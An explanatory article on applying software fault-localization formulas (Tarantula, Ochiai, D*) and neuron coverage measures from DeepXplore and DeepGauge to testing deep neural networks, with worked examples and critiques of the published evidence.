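# Neuron suspiciousness scoring and coverage-based testing of deep networks

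## How testers locate faulty lines, and what changes with a neural network

Spectrum-based fault localization is a debugging technique that ranks the parts of a program by how closely their execution is associated with failing tests. A tool records which lines each test runs and which tests fail, then gives high scores to lines that failing tests run and passing tests mostly skip. *DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) applies the same counting to trained neural networks. A neuron with a high enough output is treated as an executed line, and an input that the network gets wrong is treated as a failing test. Neurons with high scores are considered suspicious, and a developer can try to repair them or target them with new test inputs.

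Related work measures neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of test inputs activates, in the hope that inputs reaching more neurons will expose more faults. Fault localization and coverage measurement both started in ordinary software testing, where fault localization has a mixed record.

### Faults, failures and coverage

A test suite is a set of inputs, each paired with the output the program should give. A test passes if the program's output matches the expected output and fails if it doesn't. A coverage tool can record which lines each test executes. The suite's code coverage is the share of lines that at least one test executes. Low coverage means the tests leave many lines unchecked. High coverage doesn't guarantee that the program is correct, because a program can run a faulty line and still give the right output.

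A failure is a wrong output on a particular input, and a fault is the defect that causes failures. *SEMLOC* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a fault that causes failures on only some inputs. The example is a short Python function for softmax, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Exponentials of large numbers overflow, so programmers first subtract the largest number from every entry, which leaves the probabilities unchanged because a uniform shift cancels out in the division. In the faulty version, one line adds the largest number instead. Given the inputs 0 and 1, the function still returns the right probabilities, but given 1000 and 1001, the exponentials overflow to infinity and the output is not a number. All four tests in the example run the same lines in the same order, and two of them pass. Testers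 usually call a passing run through a faulty line coincidental correctness.

### Four counts and a formula

For each element of a program (a line, a block, a whole function), the tool keeps four counts: the failing tests that ran it, the failing tests that did not, the passing tests that ran it, and the passing tests that did not. The record of what ran is called a program spectrum, which gives the technique its name. Testers look first at elements that the failing tests ran and the passing tests mostly did not, just as investigators of a food-poisoning outbreak first suspect a dish that everyone who fell ill ate and almost nobody else did.

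A formula turns the four counts into a suspiciousness score. Write *f* for the number of failing tests that ran the element and *F* for all failing tests, with *p* and *P* for the passing ones. The oldest of the well-known formulas, Tarantula, is then

score = (*f*/*F*) ÷ (*f*/*F* + *p*/*P*)

The formula uses proportions, so three thousand passing tests do not outweigh three failing ones. *VoxelSBFL* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026), which applies the counting to regions of a robot's workspace, illustrates the formula with a function that computes a fee. Two tests fail and three pass. The fault is in block b5, which charges 20% of the amount instead of the intended 10%.

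| Block | Code | Failing tests that ran it (of 2) | Passing tests that ran it (of 3) | Tarantula score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | `if priority:` | 2 | 3 | 0.500 |
| b2 | `fee += 5` | 1 | 2 | 0.429 |
| b3 | `if amount_based:` | 2 | 3 | 0.500 |
| b4 | `if amount > 200:` | 2 | 1 | 0.750 |
| b5 (faulty) | `fee += 0.20 * amount` | 2 | 0 | 1.000 |
| b6 | `else: fee += 0.10 * amount` | 0 | 1 | 0.000 |
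| b7 | `else: fee += 10` | 0 | 2 | 0.000 |
| b8 | `return fee` | 2 | 3 | 0.500 |

Both failing tests ran b5 and no passing test did, so its score is 1 ÷ (1 + 0) = 1. Block b4, the condition that leads into b5, also ran in both failing tests, but one passing test ran it too, so its score is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 0.75. A programmer who reads down the ranking checks b5 first and finds the fault there.

Work on neural networks often uses two other formulas, Ochiai and D\*. Ochiai divides *f* by the square root of *F* × (*f* + *p*). D\* raises *f* to a power, usually 2 or 3, and divides by *p* + (*F* − *f*), so an element's score rises steeply with the number of failing tests that run it. On the fee program, Ochiai gives b5 a score of 1, b4 about 0.82 and the blocks that every test runs about 0.63. D\* with an exponent of 2 gives b4 a score of 4. For b5 the denominator is zero, so an implementation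 has to treat that block as infinitely suspicious. The blocks rank in the same order under each formula.

Blocks b1, b3 and b8 tie because every test runs them, which makes their counts identical. No formula that uses only the counts can separate them. This does no harm in a toy program, but in the softmax function all the lines that the tests execute tie, including the faulty one, so the scores don't help locate the fault. The technique relies on failing runs taking a different route through the program from passing runs, and a wrong operator or constant often doesn't change the route. Among 809 real bugs that Yang and colleagues collected from open-source Python projects, the faulty line tied with at least half of the executed lines in 185, or 22.9%. Ochiai failed to rank the faulty line first in 97.8% of those 185.

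### How well the counting does on programs

In *Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique*, Jones and Harrold compared Tarantula with four earlier techniques on a standard set of very small C programs with hand-seeded faults, and Tarantula performed best. Locating real bugs in larger programs has been harder. Across all 809 of the Python bugs, the best of six spectrum formulas failed to rank the faulty line first in 83.8% of cases.

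The task gets easier if the tool only has to name the right function. Shi, Li and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-based Fault Localization with a Functionality-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework*, ran Ochiai on 381 faults from Defects4J, a public collection of real Java bugs with the programmers' fixes. Ochiai ranked the faulty function first for 80 faults (about a fifth) and in the top five for 196 (about half), which is respectable for a technique that uses no information about what the code means. GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model, ranked the faulty function first for 228 when combined with a retrieval system.

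Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating & improving fault localization techniques*, asked whether researchers had been testing on the right kind of fault. Most earlier comparisons used artificial faults, which a tool or a person had put into working code, because their location is known. The team ran seven techniques on 323 real faults from Defects4J and on 3,242 artificial ones, made by altering the same statements that the real fixes had changed. Five were spectrum-based. The other two, Metallaxis and MUSE, were mutation-based, which means they make many small changes to the program, one at a time, and rerun the tests after each to see whether the outcome changes.

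The score for each fault was the rank of the faulty statement divided by the number of statements in the program, so lower scores were better.

| Technique | Mean score, artificial faults | Mean score, real faults |
|---|---|---|
| Metallaxis (mutation-based) | 0.045 | 0.075 |
| D\* | 0.054 | 0.040 |
| Ochiai | 0.055 | 0.041 |
| Tarantula | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| MUSE (mutation-based) | 0.079 | 0.206 |

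Metallaxis led on artificial faults but fell behind every spectrum formula on real ones. Part of the reason is that a mutation tool that had planted a fault by changing a plus to a minus could change it back during the search, making every failing test pass. A single swap like that rarely fixes a real bug. About a tenth of the real faults also involved statements that the mutation tool could not change, and these fell to the bottom of Metallaxis's list. The reversal depends on how the techniques are compared. If one ranks all seven on each bug and averages the ranks, Metallaxis stays ahead on real faults, because a few very large misses affect this average less than they affect the mean score.

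Pearson and colleagues also rechecked ten published claims that one technique beats another. Seven held on artificial faults, but none held on real faults, where four reversed and the other six differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The choice of formula, the subject of most of the literature, explained no more than 2% of the variation in scores after they accounted for how hard each bug was to locate. D\* placed a faulty statement in the top five for 30% of 395 real faults and in the top ten for 39%. A survey they cite found that 98% of practitioners would not look past the tenth suggestion.

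This bears directly on networks, where a fault that the experimenter planted is often the only kind whose location anyone knows.

Henry, Pradhan and Choukir (2026), in *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph*, studied which faults Ochiai finds, using 2,880 computer-generated programs that each contained one planted fault. They took the statements that Ochiai scored highest and linked the ones that depend on each other. Ochiai ranked the fault first 49% of the time when it was in the largest linked cluster and 3% of the time when it was in a smaller, detached one, though only 164 programs fell into the second group. The best predictor of success was the number of statements tied with the fault, with a rank correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.28 to 0.45 for connectivity. Using the links to break ties improved Ochiai's first-place rate by only one percentage point. Ties therefore seem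 to be the bigger obstacle, at least in generated programs.

Counting is now largely unnecessary for short programs. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) planted 610 single-line faults in solutions to programming puzzles, most under 25 lines long. They gave current coding agents the problem description and the source code, but no way to run anything. The agents named the faulty line in 98.2 to 99.9% of cases. These are artificial faults in precisely specified programs, so Pearson's warning applies. On the real Python bugs, language models that saw only the faulty function identified the right line half the time, and 82% of the time when they also had the tests and error messages. The agents succeed by reading what the code does and comparing it with what it was meant to do. A trained network has no comparable text to read, which is one reason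 a method that only counts still has some appeal there.

### Association is not cause

Block b4 in the fee program has a score of 0.75 even though it contains no fault, because the program can reach the faulty block only through b4. This is the general weakness of the method. It measures how closely each element is associated with failure, so correct elements can also score highly.

Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues (2026), in *Causality-Based Fault Localization*, list situations that association handles badly. Two faults may each be enough to cause the failure, so that fixing only one changes nothing. One fault may crash the program before another takes effect. Later code may also hide or correct the effect of a fault before it reaches the output. They propose intervening by changing a piece of code and rerunning the tests, then scoring each piece by how few simultaneous changes it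 takes to alter the failure. Changes that break passing tests count for less. On 827 Java bugs, their tool ranked the faulty element first for 103, against 89 for the best rival mutation formula on the same set of changes. This is a modest gain, and they did not compare the tool with plain spectrum-based ranking.

Intervention can also mislead a tester about where the fault is, as the fee program shows. Suppose a tester replaces the condition in b4 with one that is never true. Every amount-based order now goes to b6, which charges the correct 10%, and all five tests pass. The change gives the right fee for every possible order, because the intended rate is the same on both sides of the 200 mark. Yet a programmer reading the code would say that the mistake was the number in b5. A successful repair shows that the failure can be removed at that place, but not that the fault was there. It is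 even weaker evidence of the fault's location in a network, where there are many more places to intervene.

### Neural networks, as far as they are needed here

A neuron in an artificial neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common activation function in the work discussed below is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron has weights 1 and −2 and a bias of 0.1. For inputs 0.8 and 0.2, the sum is 0.8 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the output is 0.5. If the second input rises to 0.5, the sum falls to −0.1 and the output is 0.

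Neurons are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each pixel. Each hidden layer takes the outputs of the previous layer as its inputs. The output layer of a classifier has one neuron per category, and the softmax function usually turns its values into probabilities. Many image networks also use convolutional layers, which slide one small set of weights across the picture to produce a grid of outputs.

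A training program, rather than a programmer, sets the network's weights. It starts from random values and runs the network on many labelled examples. A loss function measures how far the network's answers are from the labels, and the program repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Researchers measure classification accuracy, the share of inputs for which the network's top answer matches the label, on examples kept out of training.

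Papers in this literature often use two public image collections. MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, 10,000 of them reserved for testing. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, also with 10,000 reserved for testing. MNIST is easy enough that even simple networks classify about 98% of it correctly, so success on MNIST alone is weak evidence for a method.

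Testers can get failures from wrong answers on the test set or from adversarial inputs, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly so that the network's answer becomes wrong. A common method uses the same gradient calculation as training, but keeps the weights fixed and finds the direction of change for each pixel that makes a mistake more likely. It then moves every pixel a little in that direction, within a set limit. The changed picture often looks the same to a person. Adversarial inputs are useful because testers can generate them on demand, but the failures they produce may have different causes from the network's ordinary mistakes.

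### A line and a neuron

Treating neurons as lines of code is difficult because the program that computes a network hardly branches. In an ordinary feed-forward network, every input goes through the same multiplications and additions in the same order, whether the answer is right or wrong. Eniser and colleagues point out that the software's control flow does not capture the network's behaviour. Line coverage would therefore give the lines the same suspiciousness score, and any difference between correct and incorrect runs must be in the values the network computes.

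A line of code either runs or doesn't, but a neuron's output can take a range of values. To get counts from these values, testers must choose an activation threshold, the output above which a neuron counts as active. With a threshold of 0.5, an output of 0.51 counts as active and 0.49 as inactive, although the next layer receives almost the same number. Changing the threshold changes the four counts, and possibly the ranking, even though the network stays the same.

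A line that did not run usually cannot have spoiled the output, but a neuron that stays at zero may be what went wrong, if the network needed it to respond. All three formulas base suspicion on activity during failing inputs, so a neuron that is never active when the network errs scores zero, however much its inactivity contributed to the error. Programs have a similar problem with faults of omission, where the defect is missing code. Pearson and colleagues put these at 30% of real bug fixes and had to invent special rules to score them.

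A network's answer also adds up contributions from a great many neurons, so Eniser and colleagues look for a set of suspicious neurons and see limited value in singling out one. But for a set, being active on failing inputs is weaker evidence of a fault. Neurons that respond to untidy handwriting will be active on many of the digits a network misreads, because untidy digits are hard to read. These neurons may be helping on every one of those inputs, much as b4 did nothing wrong by leading to b5.

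The most important difference is that a line of code has an intended meaning. Anyone who knows what softmax is can see that the faulty line should subtract, and the fee program's author could confirm that 0.20 was a slip. Nobody specified what the fortieth neuron in the third layer should output. If a scoring method ranks that neuron first, researchers have no specification to check it against and no programmer's fix like those used to grade rankings on Defects4J. Some failures may not even come from a fault in the programmer's sense. A network with 98% accuracy on MNIST misreads 200 of the 10,000 test digits, and some of those digits would puzzle a person. Where there is a real defect, it may lie in the code, the training data or the training settings, and its effects may be spread over thousands of weights. Researchers therefore need evidence beyond the counts that produced a neuron's high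 score. For example, they can change the neuron and see whether failures disappear without new ones appearing, or use networks with deliberately planted faults.

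## Neuron coverage: DeepXplore and DeepGauge

The idea of an activation threshold comes from research on coverage. To measure how much of a network a set of test inputs exercises, *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) counts the neurons whose output rises above a threshold.

DeepXplore justified neuron coverage by comparing neurons with program statements. A neuron, like a statement, uses earlier results to compute a new one and passes it on. A network has no branches that skip neurons, but a neuron with a low output has little influence on the next layer, and one with an output of zero has none, so it resembles a statement that the program skipped. The comparison is looser for outputs above zero, because a neuron's influence also depends on the weights that follow it. An output of 0.1 with a weight of 5 adds more to the next neuron than an output of 0.4 with a weight of 1.

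To show why low coverage is dangerous, Pei and colleagues describe a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces. One neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red. A picture of a clown might activate both and be classified as a car, but random tests would rarely include a clown. This is a good argument for testing rare combinations of active neurons, but neuron coverage doesn't measure combinations. An ordinary face activates the nose neuron and a red car activates the red one, so those two pictures cover both neurons without testing what happens when both are active at once.

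### The definition

Let *N* be the set of neurons, *T* the set of test inputs and *t* the activation threshold. Then

neuron coverage = (number of neurons whose output exceeds *t* on at least one input in *T*) ÷ (number of neurons in *N*)

If a picture of a red car activates five of a network's eight neurons, coverage is 5/8, or 62.5%. A second picture raises coverage only if it activates at least one of the other three. The paper's text and experiments count a neuron as covered if at least one input activates it, but the printed formula has "for all inputs" instead, which would make coverage fall as tests accumulate.

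Testers also have to decide what counts as a neuron in a convolutional layer, where one set of weights produces a grid of outputs. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) applied neuron coverage to self-driving networks, treating each grid as the output of a single neuron and comparing its average with the threshold. A neuron can therefore respond strongly to one corner of an image and still average below the threshold.

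Layers also differ in the size of their outputs. Where this was a problem, Pei and colleagues rescaled each layer separately for each input, using

scaled output = (output − layer minimum) ÷ (layer maximum − layer minimum)

For every input, the strongest neuron in the layer then gets 1 and the weakest gets 0. At least one neuron per layer therefore activates at any threshold below 1, even if all the original outputs were tiny.

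The theory does not determine the threshold. Pei and colleagues used 0 when generating most of their tests, 0.25 in one experiment and 0.75 in another, while Tian and colleagues used 0.2.

### Searching for disagreements

DeepXplore is also a tool for generating test inputs. Testers normally need a correct label for each input to know whether the network failed. DeepXplore avoids this by running several networks trained for the same task and searching for inputs on which they disagree. If an input has only one right answer and the networks disagree on it, at least one of them must be wrong. The method can't detect a mistake that all the networks share.

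The search starts from a picture *x* that every network assigns to the same class, *c*. The tool picks one network at random, network *j*, and a neuron *n* that no test has activated so far. It then changes the picture to increase

(sum of the other networks' confidence in *c*) − λ₁ × (network *j*'s confidence in *c*) + λ₂ × (output of neuron *n*)

The first two terms push network *j* away from the shared answer while keeping the others on it. The third raises the unused neuron's activation. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms, and with λ₂ at zero the tool looks only for disagreement. At each step, it computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the total, then changes the image in the direction that increases the total. It stops when the networks disagree.

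DeepXplore uses constraints to keep the pictures realistic. In most of the image experiments, it could only make the whole picture lighter or darker. From 2,000 starting pictures, it found between 827 and 1,968 inputs that caused disagreement for each of three digit-reading networks. In a driving example, a network correctly steered left on the original picture but turned right, into a guard rail, on a slightly darker version.

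Pei and colleagues included both goals because high coverage may not produce many errors, and a search for disagreement alone may find the same underlying problem repeatedly. They also retrained their digit networks with 100 generated images added to the training data. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3 percentage points more than with the same number of random or adversarial images. This result supports the tool as a whole but doesn't separate the contribution of the coverage term from that of the disagreement terms.

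### The evidence for neuron coverage

The first experiment compared neuron coverage with code coverage. Pei and colleagues gave each of fifteen networks ten random test inputs and set the threshold at 0.75. The inputs executed every line of the Python code for every network, but neuron coverage never exceeded 34%, and for three large photograph classifiers it was between 0.3% and 1.5%. The code has few branches, and Odena and Goodfellow (2018) point out in *TensorFuzz* that many of them depend on the size of the matrices, which doesn't change with the picture. The experiment shows that code coverage can't be used to distinguish a thorough test set from a poor one, but it doesn't show that neuron coverage can, since a measure may rise slowly for reasons unrelated to faults.

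At the same threshold, the full MNIST test set of 10,000 digits covered 57.7% of the 52 neurons in LeNet-1, 76.4% of the 148 in LeNet-4 and 83.6% of the 268 in LeNet-5, all small convolutional networks. In LeNet-1, 22 neurons did not pass the threshold on any test digit, although the network classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. The standard test set may leave much of the network unexamined, or some of these neurons may have lower outputs than others in their layer, so that no realistic digit would take them past 0.75. The coverage percentages can't distinguish between these explanations.

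They also depend heavily on the threshold. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, measured neuron coverage for the same three designs and for ResNet20, a 20-layer network tested on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Each column is for one trained network, run on its full standard test set.

| Threshold | LeNet-1 | LeNet-4 | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 |
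|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90.6% | 96.1% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 61.9% | 76.1% | 85.7% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 31.0% | 63.8% | 74.0% | 99.2% |
| 0.75 | 23.8% | 59.4% | 67.1% | 14.0% |

Judged by neuron coverage, ResNet20 appears almost fully tested at a threshold of 0.5 but barely tested at 0.75. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a 54-layer network, whose coverage fell from 99.95% at a threshold of 0.3 to 20.4% at 0.9.

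At a threshold of 0.75, LeNet-1's coverage is 23.8% in this table and 57.7% in the original paper. The two teams trained their networks separately, and the table's network was only 90.6% accurate. They also seem to have counted neurons differently, because the table's percentages fit a network of 42 neurons, ten fewer than Pei and colleagues list. This difference can't explain the whole gap, because even if the test set had covered all ten omitted neurons, the original coverage of the other 42 would still be 48%.

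With a threshold of zero, neuron coverage is easy to satisfy. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) objected in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that a handful of inputs can reach 100%. Odena and Goodfellow cite the same team's finding that 25 random MNIST images gave nearly full coverage of a digit classifier.

Pei and colleagues also tested whether different kinds of input activate different neurons. They ran LeNet-5 on 100 pairs of images of the same digit and 100 pairs of images of different digits. Each image activated about 84 of the 268 neurons. Pairs of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, and pairs of different digits shared 45.9. Activity clearly depends on the digit, as expected in a network trained to tell digits apart. But even pairs of different digits shared far more active neurons than the 26 or so expected from two random sets of that size, which means that many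 neurons respond to digits in general.

The result suggests that a test set with all ten digits tends to cover more neurons than a set with one. Usman and colleagues confirmed this for most of the measures they tried, using sets of 800 images each. At a threshold of zero, however, images of a single digit were enough to reach 100% neuron coverage. A tester can also count the different digits in a set from its labels, without measuring coverage. The overlap experiment doesn't address the harder question of whether, among images of one digit, those that activate new neurons are more likely to reveal new mistakes.

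The last piece of evidence comes closest to testing what the coverage term adds. Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on 2,000 MNIST images three times with the term off (λ₂ = 0) and three times with it on (λ₂ = 1). They measured the diversity of the generated images by L1 distance, the sum of absolute pixel differences between two images.

| Run | L1 distance, off → on | Neuron coverage, off → on | Disagreements found, off → on |
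|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237.9 → 283.3 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 871 → 776 |
| 2 | 194.6 → 253.2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 789 → 680 |
| 3 | 170.8 → 182.7 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 734 → 658 |

Distance rose by 7 to 30%, coverage rose by little more than one percentage point, and the tool found 10 to 14% fewer disagreements. Pei and colleagues consider the drop in disagreements acceptable, because a tool can inflate its count by making tiny changes to one successful image.

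This distance is a weak measure of diversity, though, because it compares each generated image only with the image it started from. A batch of nearly identical pictures would score highly if they were all far from the original. In this experiment, the tool could also only change the brightness of the whole picture, so a larger distance mostly means a larger change in brightness. The coverage term did move the generated images further from their starting points, but the experiment gives no evidence that the resulting failures had more varied causes.

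### DeepGauge's finer measures

*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu et al., 2018) raised two objections to DeepXplore's definition. First, the definition applies one threshold to every neuron, although some neurons have high outputs on almost every input and others stay low. Second, the scaling depends on the input, so a scaled output of 0.3 on one picture may represent a stronger response than 0.3 on another.

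Their alternative starts by running the training data through the network and recording each neuron's lowest and highest output. This gives each neuron its own range, which stays the same for every test input. They then define several measures:

- k-multisection coverage divides each neuron's range into *k* equal sections. Coverage is the number of sections that the test inputs reach, added up over all neurons, divided by *k* times the number of neurons.
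- Boundary coverage looks outside the range. Each neuron has one region below its lowest training output and one above its highest, and coverage is the share of all these regions that the tests reach.
- Strong activation coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test pushes above their highest training output.
- Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that rank among the *k* most active in their layer on at least one input.

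Ma and colleagues also count the distinct combinations of most active neurons across the layers, which comes closer to the problem of the clown. On large networks, the count quickly becomes uninformative because almost every picture produces a new combination. In a 50-layer network, a sample of 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 combinations, even when only the most active neuron in each layer was considered.

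Sun and colleagues proposed a separate approach based on modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), an avionics testing rule that requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. In the sign-sign version, two inputs cover a pair of neurons in adjacent layers if switching between the inputs changes whether each neuron in the pair is on or off, while every other neuron in the earlier layer keeps its state.

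### Three neurons and four inputs

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose a layer has three neurons, A, B and C, and a tester runs four inputs.

| Neuron | Range in training | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| B | 0 to 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| C | 0 to 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

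At a threshold of 0.25, each neuron is active at least once, so neuron coverage is 3/3, or 100%. At 0.75, only neuron A is ever active, so coverage is 1/3.

For k-multisection coverage with *k* = 4, neuron A's sections are each 0.25 wide, and all four of its outputs fall in the top section. B's sections are 0.1 wide, and its outputs fall in all four. C's sections are 0.2 wide, and its outputs fall in three. Together, the outputs cover 1 + 4 + 3 = 8 of the 12 sections. The other measures can be calculated from the same outputs.

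| Measure | Covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.25 | A, B, C | 100% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | A | 33% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75, after layer scaling | A, C | 67% |
| k-multisection, *k* = 4 | 8 of 12 sections | 67% |
| k-multisection, *k* = 8 | 9 of 24 sections | 38% |
| Boundary | 0 of 6 regions | 0% |
| Strong activation | none | 0% |
| Top-1 | A | 33% |
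| Top-2 | A, B, C | 100% |

The measures even differ on which neuron is best tested. A passes both thresholds on every input, but it is the least tested by k-multisection because no input has made it produce a low or middle output. B never passes 0.75, on these inputs or in training, yet the four inputs cover its whole range.

Layer scaling raises C's output on input 2 from 0.72 to 0.84, which passes the higher threshold. B's unscaled output is larger on input 4 than on input 3, but its scaled output falls from 0.13 to 0 because B has the lowest output in the layer on input 4. Ma and colleagues criticized this inconsistency.

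The finer measure also has an arbitrary setting, *k*. Doubling *k* cuts coverage from 67% to 38% on the same tests. Four inputs can reach at most four sections of any neuron, so with *k* = 1,000 coverage could not exceed 0.4%.

### Do the finer measures detect failures?

Ma and colleagues reasoned that a useful coverage measure should distinguish inputs that a network handles correctly from inputs that fool it. They measured coverage on the ordinary test set, then added an equal number of adversarial images and measured it again. They used four attack methods on the LeNet networks and three on two large photograph classifiers. DeepXplore's neuron coverage hardly changed at any of the four thresholds they tried.

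Adding adversarial inputs to the test set usually raised the coverage measures that DeepGauge introduced. On LeNet-4, inputs from one attack raised boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2% and strong activation coverage from 13.5% to 27.7%. With *k* = 10,000, k-multisection coverage rose from 39.7% to 52.3%.

Adding images doubles the size of the test set, however, and coverage can never fall when a set grows. This is a particular problem for k-multisection coverage because it has so many sections to fill. On LeNet-4 it rose by 10 to 13 points under every attack, and 10,000 more ordinary digits might have produced much of that increase. Size doesn't explain the large rise in strong activation coverage, because an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the network added just as many images and left the figure unchanged at 13.5%. But that result also shows that a test set can gain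 thousands of adversarial images without any increase in strong activation coverage.

Usman and colleagues controlled for test set size by keeping each set at 1,000 images and replacing up to a tenth of them with adversarial ones. Ten of the fourteen measures and settings they tried rose as the adversarial share grew, including DeepGauge's k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage. Neuron coverage rose at a threshold of 0.5 but stayed about the same at 0, 0.2 and 0.75. Later studies took up the separate question of whether DeepGauge's measures help testers find a network's ordinary mistakes.

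Some of the measures give very different values on different teams' networks. For LeNet-1 on the ordinary test set, k-multisection coverage with *k* = 1,000 was 64.5% in the DeepGauge experiments and 60.2% in those of Usman and colleagues. Boundary coverage was 43.3% and 0.9%, respectively.

### What suspiciousness scoring takes over

Eniser and colleagues borrow only DeepXplore's yes-or-no test of whether a neuron was active on an input. Their scores don't use the coverage percentage or DeepGauge's sections.

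The threshold can therefore change which neurons look suspicious as well as the coverage. Suppose the network in the example gets inputs 1 and 3 right and inputs 2 and 4 wrong. With a threshold of 0.25, C is active on both failing inputs and neither of the others, so its Tarantula score is 1, the highest possible. B is active only on input 1, which the network gets right, so it scores 0. A is active on all four inputs and scores 0.5, like the blocks of the fee program that every test ran. With a threshold of 0.75, A still scores 0.5, but C is never active, so there is no longer any reason to suspect it based on the counts.

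## How DeepFault scores neurons

DeepFault takes a trained network and a labelled test set and returns a list of suspicious neurons. Eniser and colleagues then alter test images to make the listed neurons more active, but the scores don't depend on that step.

### From test run to ranking

DeepFault analyses each class of input separately, so a digit network gets one ranking for images of 3s and another for images of 4s. Eniser and colleagues do this because images of the same class produce similar activity. Separate analysis also avoids a misleading result when some classes are harder than others. Suppose a network misclassifies 10 of 1,000 ones and 90 of 1,000 eights. A neuron that responds to loops is active on 90% of the eights and 10% of the ones, whether or not the network classifies them correctly. If a tester pools the two digits, the neuron is active on 82% of the failures and 48%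 of the successes, so it looks suspicious just because eights are harder. If the tester analyses each digit separately, the neuron is active on the same share of failures as successes.

For each image, the program checks whether each hidden neuron's output exceeds the activation threshold and whether the network's answer is right, then adds one to the matching count. The four totals are the neuron's hit spectrum. An invented neuron, A, might have this hit spectrum on 1,000 images of one class:

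| Neuron A | Network wrong | Network right |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 36 | 480 |
| Inactive | 4 | 480 |

The four counts always add up to the number of images.

The counting takes little computation. Rashedi and Schupp (2025), in *Efficient Hit-Spectrum-Guided Fast Gradient Sign Method*, represent a layer's activity on each image as a list of ones and zeros and add the whole list to the totals in one operation. On 1,280 images and a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, their program took 0.25 seconds, compared with 27 seconds for the original DeepFault code. Their program was faster partly because it scores one chosen layer instead of the whole network.

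DeepFault scores only hidden neurons. Eniser and colleagues treat the input neurons as correct by construction, since they hold the data and are always active. They leave out the output neurons because these merely combine values from the last hidden layer and, in their view, have limited influence on the network's behaviour. That reason is questionable, because the weights leading into the output layer are also learned and can be wrong. A better reason is that scoring output neurons would be circular. On images of 4s, the output neuron for 9 has the highest value exactly when the network misclassifies a 4 as a 9, so a high score for that neuron would add no information beyond the error itself.

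The program then scores each neuron by applying a formula to its hit spectrum, and keeps the *k* neurons with the highest scores. Eniser and colleagues tried values of *k* from 1 to 10 on the MNIST networks, which had 150 or 160 hidden neurons, and from 10 to 50 on the CIFAR-10 networks, which had 512 neurons in their fully connected hidden layers.

When neurons have the same suspiciousness score, DeepFault ranks those in deeper layers first, on the grounds that deeper layers learn more meaningful representations of the input. But depth is a poor guide to where a fault lies, because a bad weight in an early layer changes the values that every later layer receives. An earlier fault may therefore cause deeper neurons to behave differently on failing inputs.

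### Three formulas on three neurons

The formulas are the ones that testers use on programs. For a neuron that is active on *f* of the *F* failures and *p* of the *P* successes, they are

Tarantula = (*f*/*F*) ÷ (*f*/*F* + *p*/*P*)

Ochiai = *f* ÷ √(*F* × (*f* + *p*))

D\* = *f*³ ÷ (*p* + *F* − *f*)

Tarantula compares the share of failures on which a neuron is active (*f*/*F*) with the share of successes on which it is active (*p*/*P*). If *r* is the first share divided by the second, the score is *r* ÷ (1 + *r*). The score is 0.5 when the two shares are equal and rises with *r*, so Tarantula ranks neurons by *r*.

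Ochiai equals the square root of (*f*/*F*) × (*f*/(*f* + *p*)), the geometric mean of two proportions. The first is again the share of failures on which the neuron is active, and the second is the share of failures among the images on which it is active. A neuron therefore scores high only if it is active on many failures and few other images.

The denominator of D\* is the number of images that lower the neuron's score, which are the correctly classified images on which it is active and the misclassified images on which it is inactive. Eniser and colleagues used an exponent of 3. Unlike the other two scores, D\* has no upper limit, so its values are useful only for ranking neurons on the same test set.

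Suppose the network gets 40 of the 1,000 images wrong and 960 right. These counts are close to those for one digit class in the MNIST networks that Eniser and colleagues tested. Neuron A is the one in the table above. Neuron B is active on only four images, all of which the network gets wrong, and neuron C is active on every image.

| Neuron | Active on failures (of 40) | Active on successes (of 960) | Tarantula | Ochiai | D\* |
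|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 480 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 96.4 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.8 |
| C | 40 | 960 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 66.7 |

Neuron C is active on every image, so its activity gives no information about failure. Tarantula and Ochiai rank it last, but D\* ranks it far above B. D\* cubes the number of failures on which a neuron is active, and for C the cube of 40 outweighs the 960 successes that count against it. A neuron that is active on 20 of the 40 failures outranks C under D\* only if it is active on fewer than 100 of the 960 successes. If it were active on 150 successes, it would rank below C, even though its activation rate would be more than three times as high on failures as on successes.

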